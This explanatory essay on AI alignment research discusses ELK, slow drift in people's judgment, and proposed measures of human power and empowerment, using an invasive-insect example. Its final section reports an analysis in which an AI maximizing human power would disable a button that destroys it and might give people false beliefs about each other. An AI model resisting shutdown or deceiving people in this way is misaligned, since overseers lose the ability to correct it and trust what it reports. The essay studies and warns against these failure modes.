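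The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and colleagues wrote the ELK report, also had in mind training AI on judgments made in advance. The online discussion *How is ARC planning to use ELK?* describes a hope of training AI on the question "How much do we like the actions proposed by this system?" This is ordinary training from human feedback if overseers know everything the AI knows, and otherwise ELK would supply the facts they are missing.

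One participant worried about satisfying desires that people would rather not have, such as a wish to hurt others to get ahead. The reply was that AI should give people the time, space and safety to work out what they want, and that they should decide when AI gets involved without being forced by competitive pressure. This doesn't fully answer the worry, because some people may use the time and space to become more set on hurting others.

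### When people drift slowly

Some changes could impair people's judgment without anyone intending it. Christiano and colleagues imagine a slightly different atmosphere that causes no obvious illness but slowly drives people mad. Averaging makes this problem worse, because if people stay sane in only one of 1,000 possible atmospheres, the opinions they hold there look like the exception, as the paperclip lover's opinions did.

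Christiano and colleagues would therefore let the AI depart from the average when one situation is closest to the conditions in which people have lived until now. They don't give the same privilege to what would happen if the AI did nothing, because a manipulator may already be influencing that. They also recommend gradual change, which the AI could support by shielding people from some new conditions or agreeing with other AI systems to introduce changes slowly. They regard this as a general problem with rapid technological change, which AI could make worse, and expect fairly simple reasoning to be enough at first.

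Gradual change helps only if the overseer compares each stage with the countryside as it was before the insect's release. Suppose the insect kills 0.01% of the remaining native beetles each day. A delegate who compares each day with the next won't notice the loss, but only a third of the beetles will be left after thirty years. People also have to be able to control the pace of the change, and they can't control how fast a released insect breeds.

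### Can anyone measure the options a plan leaves open?

"Keep options open" is easier to apply if someone can say how many options a plan leaves. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, define a person's power by the goals they could achieve. For each goal *g* that a person might have, *C*(*g*) is the probability that they would achieve it if they tried, reduced somewhat if it takes a long time. Their power in bits is

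*I* = log₂ Σ *C*(*g*)²

where the sum covers every goal on the list. Someone who can choose with certainty among eight outcomes has log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Squaring favors reliable options, so two certain outcomes count for more than four that each have a 50% chance. (The exponent can be any number above 1, but Heitzig and Potham consider 2 a natural choice.) The AI doesn't need to know which goal the person actually has.

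To apply this to the insect, suppose people in year thirty might want a good harvest or a countryside with native beetles. Ignoring the reduction for delay, invented probabilities give these results:

| Decision | Chance of a good harvest | Chance of keeping the beetles | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 60% | 100% | 0.44 bits |
| Release, if the risk is 2% | 90% | 98% | 0.82 bits |
| Release, if the risk is 40% | 90% | 60% | 0.23 bits |

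Releasing the insect leaves people with more power than refusing if the risk is below about 26%, and less if it is higher. The AI's estimate of 2% to 40% extends to both sides of that threshold, so the overseer still needs a forecast of the risk to tell which choice leaves people with more power.

The answer also depends on how finely the list divides people's goals. If the list has a separate entry for each of ten beetle species that would all die out together, the break-even risk falls from 26% to about 2.3%. Heitzig and Potham suggest deriving the list from what language models have learned about human goals in general. This would stop a company from writing its own list, but it wouldn't show whether the ten species should count as one goal or ten.

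Other measures can give quite different answers. An older one, called empowerment, is the maximum amount of information that a person's actions can transmit to future states of the world, regardless of the person's goals. A farmer with a panel of twenty colored lights has 20 bits of empowerment, because the lights can show about a million patterns. A farmer who can choose among eight crops has 3 bits.

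In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) compare both measures with a third: how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. Someone whose crop selector always delivers the wrong crop gets a perfect score on this third measure if each choice leads to a different wrong crop, even though they never get what they want. In simulations of simple random worlds, the three measures were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't claim that any of the three would be a safe goal for an AI by itself.

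Overseers can monitor people's power using records of how people use an AI system. From these records, they can estimate how often people achieve their goals and how often they would have done so by chance. The gap between these rates gives a lower limit on how much the outcomes depend on what people are trying to do. An overseer could use it to notice that farmers are losing control of their land from one season to the next, but it covers only seasons that have already happened.

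### Whose options?

A plan can increase one person's options by reducing another's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) give the example of an AI that reserves scarce meeting rooms for a manager, making it harder for everyone else to meet. They trained assistants to increase one user's influence over what happened in small simulated grids, where movable boxes could block people's paths. They then compared a bystander's influence with what it would have been under a reference assistant, such as one that acted at random.

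The bystander lost influence in 27% to 96% of the generated layouts, depending on the conditions. The assistant's objective made a large difference even in the same layout, and more capable assistants didn't always do more harm. The percentages don't carry over to farms or offices because these worlds are very simple. But the results show why an overseer shouldn't accept "this plan gives people more options" without asking which people. For example, releasing the insect may give farmers more options and leave a neighboring state with an insect it didn't want.

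Heitzig and Potham combine people's scores in a way that protects those with the least power:

*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*I*)

The sum covers everyone affected, and ξ determines how strongly the measure opposes inequality. If eight people each have only one choice between two outcomes and ξ = 3, taking that choice away from one of them is never worth it, however much power the other seven gain. Someone still has to choose ξ and decide how to count people who may never be born.

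There is little evidence yet on how AI affects people's options outside simulations. *Who's in Charge?* leaves the most relevant cases, where AI narrows the range of actions available to people, to future research.

### Plans that have to commit

An overseer who rejected every plan that closes off an option could never approve a dam, because flooding a valley rules out other uses of it. But rejecting the dam means going without its electricity, and an option is worth little if nobody is ever allowed to use it.

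Heitzig and Potham's measure reflects this because it counts only goals that people can achieve. An AI that tries to increase it will hesitate before an irreversible act but eventually obey. In their example, a person wants the AI to do A or B and presses the wrong button 10% of the time. Each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1%. If the AI obeys at once, the person's score for getting what they want is 0.89. If it asks for confirmation once, the score rises to 0.96, and asking a second time lowers it slightly. If the person presses the wrong button only 1% of the time, the AI does best to obey immediately.

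Such an AI would also make binding promises about its own behavior. A promise removes some of the AI's options, but people can plan better when they know what it will do. An overseer can increase other people's options in the same way. An overseer who commits money to removing the insect if it spreads can't spend that money on anything else, but farmers across the border can plant their crops with more confidence.

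Rivals make it harder to reconcile commitment with flexible influence. If two groups want the same river valley, a group that waits to learn what it wants may lose the valley to the one that builds first. The assumption that people can let AI wait without serious loss is therefore weakest where an early, irreversible move secures a lasting advantage.

Using the measure as a limit is probably safer than telling an AI to maximize it. The overseer could let the AI pursue some other goal, provided that people's total power doesn't fall. Heitzig and Potham mention this possibility but warn that there may be no plan that satisfies such a limit. If farmers will lose either their harvest or their beetles whatever the overseer does, the overseer has to choose between those losses.

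Maximizing the measure has worrying side effects. In Heitzig and Potham's analysis, an AI that people depend on would usually let them pause it, but would tend to disable a button that destroyed it, because losing the AI would permanently reduce their power. It might also give people false beliefs about one another to help them cooperate. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing the AI for the gap between what people believe about each other and what it predicts. An overseer who relies on honest reports would need at least that protection, and should keep the off switch out of the AI's control no matter how highly its plans score.
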